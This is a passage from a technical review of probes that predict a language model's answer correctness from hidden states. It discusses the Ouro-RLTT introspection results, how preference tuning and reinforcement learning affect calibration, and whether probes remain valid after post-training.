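Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. A head that reads only the question can't be tested this way, because it gives both answers the same score. The test needs a probe that reads part of the response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested such a probe on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, using several sampled answers to each logic puzzle. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in responses that had not yet stated an answer.

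In 73 pairs of responses from 43 held-out puzzles, the probe scored the eventually correct response higher 74% of the time (95% interval, 64% to 83%). Token probabilities and features of the question did so 52% of the time, so the probe was detecting more than the question's difficulty.

However, the information was also available in the text. A simple classifier that counts words in the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs, and DeBERTa, a separate language model fine-tuned on the text, did so in 72%. On an earlier set of puzzles, the probe did better than DeBERTa in one comparison of this kind, so text classifiers may sometimes miss information.

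Timing seems to explain much of the signal. In 185 of the 237 pairs in the newer set, the wrong response stated its answer first. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the rest. It may mostly be detecting that a response is about to rush to an answer, which a reader can also see in the wording. The result has not yet been replicated elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% with a related model, and both intervals include chance.

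### What self-knowledge can mean, and why difficulty is still useful

A hidden state depends on both the text and the model's weights, so a head reads self-knowledge in the strict sense only if the weights contribute information about the model's success that another capable reader couldn't get from the same text. By that standard, the evidence supports a small amount of self-knowledge for factual recall, and none for mathematics when the head reads the hidden state at the end of the question. The information seems to reflect how familiar the subject is and how strongly the model recalls something about it, so it is little help in detecting falsehoods that the model recalls confidently. None of these experiments shows that the model itself uses the information.

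For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the head reads the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty. A system that passes likely failures to a person has to identify the questions the model will get wrong, and a difficulty detector trained on that model's record can do this. Xiao and colleagues used their shared predictor, with the answers visible, to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept. At an error rate of 5%, it accepted 30.0% more answers than Llama's own P(True) did and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama's record alone.

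A difficulty detector can also work without access to the model it describes. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a strong open model could estimate the uncertainty of a closed one, given a small set of graded answers.

A difficulty detector's weakness on new topics is more serious. If a head has learned which subject areas a model is bad at, it has little basis for predictions in an area absent from its training data, as the text classifier's fall from 0.83 to 0.58 on ParaRel shows. A difficulty detector is also poorly suited to choosing between two equally capable models. The choice affects accuracy only when one model is right and the other wrong, and on those questions even the self-probes were close to chance.

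## Heads on models after preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) heads only on pretrained models, which learn to imitate text. Most models in use have also had post-training, in which developers train them on example dialogues, reward answers that people prefer, or reward answers that pass an automatic check. Post-training often makes a model's output probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers are right. A head makes its prediction from hidden states, so it might still be calibrated when the output probabilities are not.

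### A repair with a single number

In a quick side experiment in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested an assistant that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answers people prefer. On multiple-choice questions, its probabilities were badly calibrated. The researchers then divided the model's raw score $z_i$ for each option by a temperature $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

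$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. With $T=2.5$, the first option's probability falls to about 68% and the others rise to about 11% each. The adjustment lowers the model's confidence without changing which option it chooses.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the tuned model's calibration on all three evaluations they tried. The tuning had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence by a similar factor on each. They weren't surprised by the overconfidence, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They warned, though, that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair, and that some of their methods might not work as well on tuned models. They didn't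 train a P(IK) head on a tuned model.

Later studies differ on which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, and more so the longer it lasted, while RLHF afterwards added little further damage. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard method, generally raised accuracy but gave a higher ECE and a lower AUROC than the supervised stage before it. The lower AUROC is more serious, since rescaling can't restore a lost ranking. The study's reward model, which scores answers during training, may have contributed, because it consistently gave the same bad answer a higher score when the stated confidence was higher.

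Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to two other causes. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training for a high score rewards guessing. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. That bias could affect P(True), but a question-only head avoids it because it never receives an answer.

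### Three claims that need different tests

People who say that heads "work" on tuned models could mean any of these:

- Someone can train a new head on the tuned model and get useful predictions.
- The new head is as good as one trained the same way on the base model.
- A head trained before the tuning still works on the new weights.

Researchers need only the tuned model to test whether a new head is useful. To test whether tuning did any harm, they need heads on both the original and tuned models, evaluated on the same questions. They can test whether an old head still works by running it on the tuned model without retraining it.

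Most studies test heads only on the tuned model, so they can show that a signal is present but not whether tuning changed it. If a head on the tuned model has an AUROC of 0.80, a head on the base model might have had 0.90 or 0.70. Good calibration on familiar questions is even weaker evidence about the effects of tuning, because a new head trained on the tuned model's answers, marked right or wrong, tends to be well calibrated on such questions however distorted the model's output probabilities are.

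### New heads on tuned models

There is plenty of evidence that new heads can work. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer on instruction-tuned models, and Yang and colleagues' benchmark included instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

In July 2026 Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The model receives a question, usually with several retrieved news articles, then reasons and gives an answer with a probability. It was right about 37% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

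On 302 test questions with ten answers each, the probe and the model's verbalised confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. On questions from two other news sources, the probe's ECE was also lower, but by less (0.064 against 0.089, and 0.140 against 0.178).

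This comparison favours the probe. Only the probe learned from marked answers, and because the two methods ranked answers equally well, recalibration could probably have closed much of the gap. The researchers also appear to have chosen the probe's type, layer and reading position from more than 700 combinations by comparing their scores on the same 302 questions.

That probe reads most of the model's reasoning, but probes that read only the prompt also reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so a question-only head can rank this model's forecasts about as well as one applied later. These probes may partly be detecting whether the articles point to an obvious answer, since the model was right on 86% to 94% of the questions whose articles mentioned the correct answer and on only 26% to 33% of the others.

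Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The probes had ECEs of 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for verbalised confidence. Their AUROCs were also higher, by 0.10 and 0.09. However, GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during the reasoning that the probe read. On the 423 usable responses without such a draft, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with an interval that included zero. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes stated a probability midway, and without those responses the lead was 0.110 (95% interval, 0.069 to 0.149). The tests didn't compare these models with their pretrained versions, so they can't show how post-training affected the signal.

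### Heads on base and tuned versions of a model

The closest comparison for question-only heads is in an appendix by Lugoloobi and colleagues. They trained a new probe for each of four relatives of Qwen2.5-7B, using that model's own answers to mathematics problems. These are the AUROCs:

| Version | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.769 | 0.666 |
| Instruct | 0.838 | 0.777 |
| Specialised in mathematics | 0.846 | 0.767 |
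| Reasoning (R1-Distill) | 0.739 | 0.640 |

The base and Instruct versions give the cleanest comparison, because the mathematics version also had extra pretraining. The Instruct probe did clearly better on both datasets. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each AUROC on it has a standard error below 0.01 by a standard approximation, and the difference on MATH is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the higher AUROC doesn't show that tuning added information to the hidden states, because tuning can raise AUROC just by making the model's answers more consistent. Suppose the base model has an expected accuracy of 0.7 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, and a head predicts both exactly. Its AUROC for single sampled answers is 0.70. If tuning moves the expected accuracies to 0.9 and 0.1, a perfect head's AUROC rises to 0.90, even though the head was already perfect and the model's average accuracy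 is still 50%.

The prompt format may also matter, because the probes read positions in the chat template, and a base model may have had little training on that template. The study also reports no calibration figures for these four models.

Longer reasoning could explain the reasoning version's lower scores without any damage from training, since it can make success harder to predict from the question even when the weights stay the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, which has three levels of reasoning effort. On problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 at low effort to 0.691 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 84%.

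The headline figure for this effect, a fall in average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 across three other datasets, is weaker evidence. On MATH, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.848 at low effort to 0.855 at high effort. Most of the average drop came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The model got 28 of them right at high effort, so the AUROC of 0.375 there depends on how the probe scored the two problems the model got wrong.

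### Mathematics before and after reinforcement learning

Sarfati and colleagues also ran a before-and-after test, using mathematics instead of forecasts. They compared Qwen3-8B with a copy they trained further using DCPO, which rewards correct answers and calibrated stated confidence separately. For each model, they trained a probe on about 4,000 MATH problems and tested it on 145 harder problems from the AIME and AMC competitions, with four answers to each.

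| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best AUROC without a probe | 0.752 | 0.865 |
| Probe's ECE | 0.083 | 0.143 |
| Best ECE without a probe | 0.270 | 0.125 |

Among methods without a probe, token probabilities gave the best ranking for both models. Recalibrated token probabilities gave the best calibration before the training, and recalibrated verbalised confidence gave the best after it. The paper reports that the tuned probe's ECE is worse by 0.040, but the two published figures differ by only 0.018.

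The probe still ranked the tuned model's answers best, but its ECE rose, and recalibrated verbalised confidence now had a lower ECE. Recalibrated verbalised confidence could also have a lower ECE than the probes on MATH-500, which resembles the probe's training problems. A probe may therefore have little or no calibration advantage when the model has been trained to state its confidence honestly.

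Two controls support the claim that the probes read something real. Probes trained on random labels, and probes trained on hidden states shuffled between answers, both scored near chance. These controls rule out a mistake in the procedure, but they don't make the two models comparable:

- The starting model was probably not a pure base model. It appears to be the released Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode that the researchers switched off.
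- The tuned model also had to state its confidence, while the original only had to solve the problem.
- Each probe predicted its own model's answers and read its own best layer, 18 before the training and 21 after.
- The probes read the state just before the final answer, so they are closer to P(True) than to P(IK).

Another difficulty is that some of the problems used to train the tuned model's probe were also in the model's reinforcement learning data, through the DeepScaleR collection. If the model does better on problems it was trained on, the probe may overestimate its success on new ones. Sarfati and colleagues warn that similar probe results for the two models don't show that training left the hidden states unchanged.

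### Related signals before and after tuning

Studies of probes for other targets use better series of checkpoints. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested probes that predicted whether statements were true from the hidden states of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models. Whatever the number of training labels, the probes made fewer errors on the versions after supervised tuning, preference tuning and the final stage than on the base model.

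*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used a memory task in which the prompt assigns a task to each of several names, adds distracting text, and then asks for the task of one name. For OLMo-2-7B, new probes identified the right task 78.7% of the time on the base model and 95.3% after supervised tuning. The model's own failures fell from 194 to 58 per 400 trials at the same stage. Probe accuracy then levelled off through preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

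These results make it less likely that post-training generally erases information from hidden states. But tuning can change whether the model will answer correctly, unlike whether a statement is true or which task belongs to a name.

### Using an old head on new weights

A head trained before tuning can fail afterward in two ways. Tuning can change the hidden states, so the head's weights no longer point in the right direction. Tuning can also change the model's answers. If the expected accuracy on a question rises from 0.6 to 0.95 while the hidden state at the end of the question stays the same, the head still predicts 0.6 and is underconfident.

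Gottesman and Geva's probe failed in the second way when fine-tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on some subjects. This is the most direct evidence about reusing a predictor of success, although the model was fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, not preference-tuned.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how much retraining probes helps by testing them on their memory task during a model's reinforcement learning on coding problems. The accuracy of a probe trained at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Retraining recovered about half of the loss. The rest could have occurred because the information was gone or because a linear probe could no longer extract it. They also cite a 2026 study by Duan, *Do activation monitors survive model updates?*, which found that updates resembling fine-tuning made old probes stale, while compressing the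 weights to lower precision did not.

Probes for the truth of statements have transferred better from base models to post-trained ones. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes trained on the base version of Mistral-7B were about as accurate on the Instruct version as probes trained on the Instruct version, or more accurate. On statements about cities, the base-trained probe scored 95.8% and the Instruct-trained probe 95.9%. On translations from Spanish, the base-trained probe scored 88.8% and the Instruct-trained probe 84.1%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

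Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, study something closer to self-knowledge. Their probe reads a model's state just before the model writes a value in a software tool call, and predicts whether that value will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.986, and 0.982 at the next checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning, though it is unclear from the description whether they retrained the probe for that checkpoint. They warn that the probe's accuracy drops outside the dataset, model and temperature it was trained for.

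Where a head reads may affect how well it still works after post-training. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. For two models with checkpoints from each stage, Laubrock swapped hidden states between versions. From the middle layers on, the states at positions after the text carried the change in behaviour, while those within the text did not. Question-only heads usually read close to where this change occurred. A head trained before post-training may therefore be more affected there than a probe that reads the middle of a passage, but none of these studies tested this on a success predictor.

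### The missing experiment

None of these studies cleanly tests whether a question-only head still works after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Such a test would start with a base model such as OLMo, whose developer has published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. It would use questions that appear in none of the post-training data and give every checkpoint the same plain prompt. The effect of the chat template would need to be tested separately.

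Researchers would sample many answers per question from each checkpoint, estimate expected accuracy, and train the same kind of head on each checkpoint at the same layer and position. They would then test three versions of the base model's head on every later checkpoint: unchanged, recalibrated on a few graded answers, and fully retrained. If recalibration restores the scores, tuning has mostly shifted their scale. If only retraining works, either the directions that predict accuracy have moved or the model now succeeds on different questions.

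To separate those two causes, researchers should also train a head on the tuned model's hidden states to predict which questions the base model gets right, and compare it with a head trained on the base model's own states. Both heads have the same target, so a lower score for the tuned states would mean that tuning had removed information about the base model's success or made it harder for a head to extract. Repeating the comparison with the tuned model's success as the target would show whether tuning had added information about the new answers.

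Each result should include ranking, calibration and the score of a constant guess, alongside recalibrated output probabilities from the same checkpoint. Repeating the experiment with ordinary rewards for correct answers and with rewards for calibrated confidence would also help. Sarfati and colleagues leave open whether training a model to state its confidence accurately improves or degrades the internal signal.
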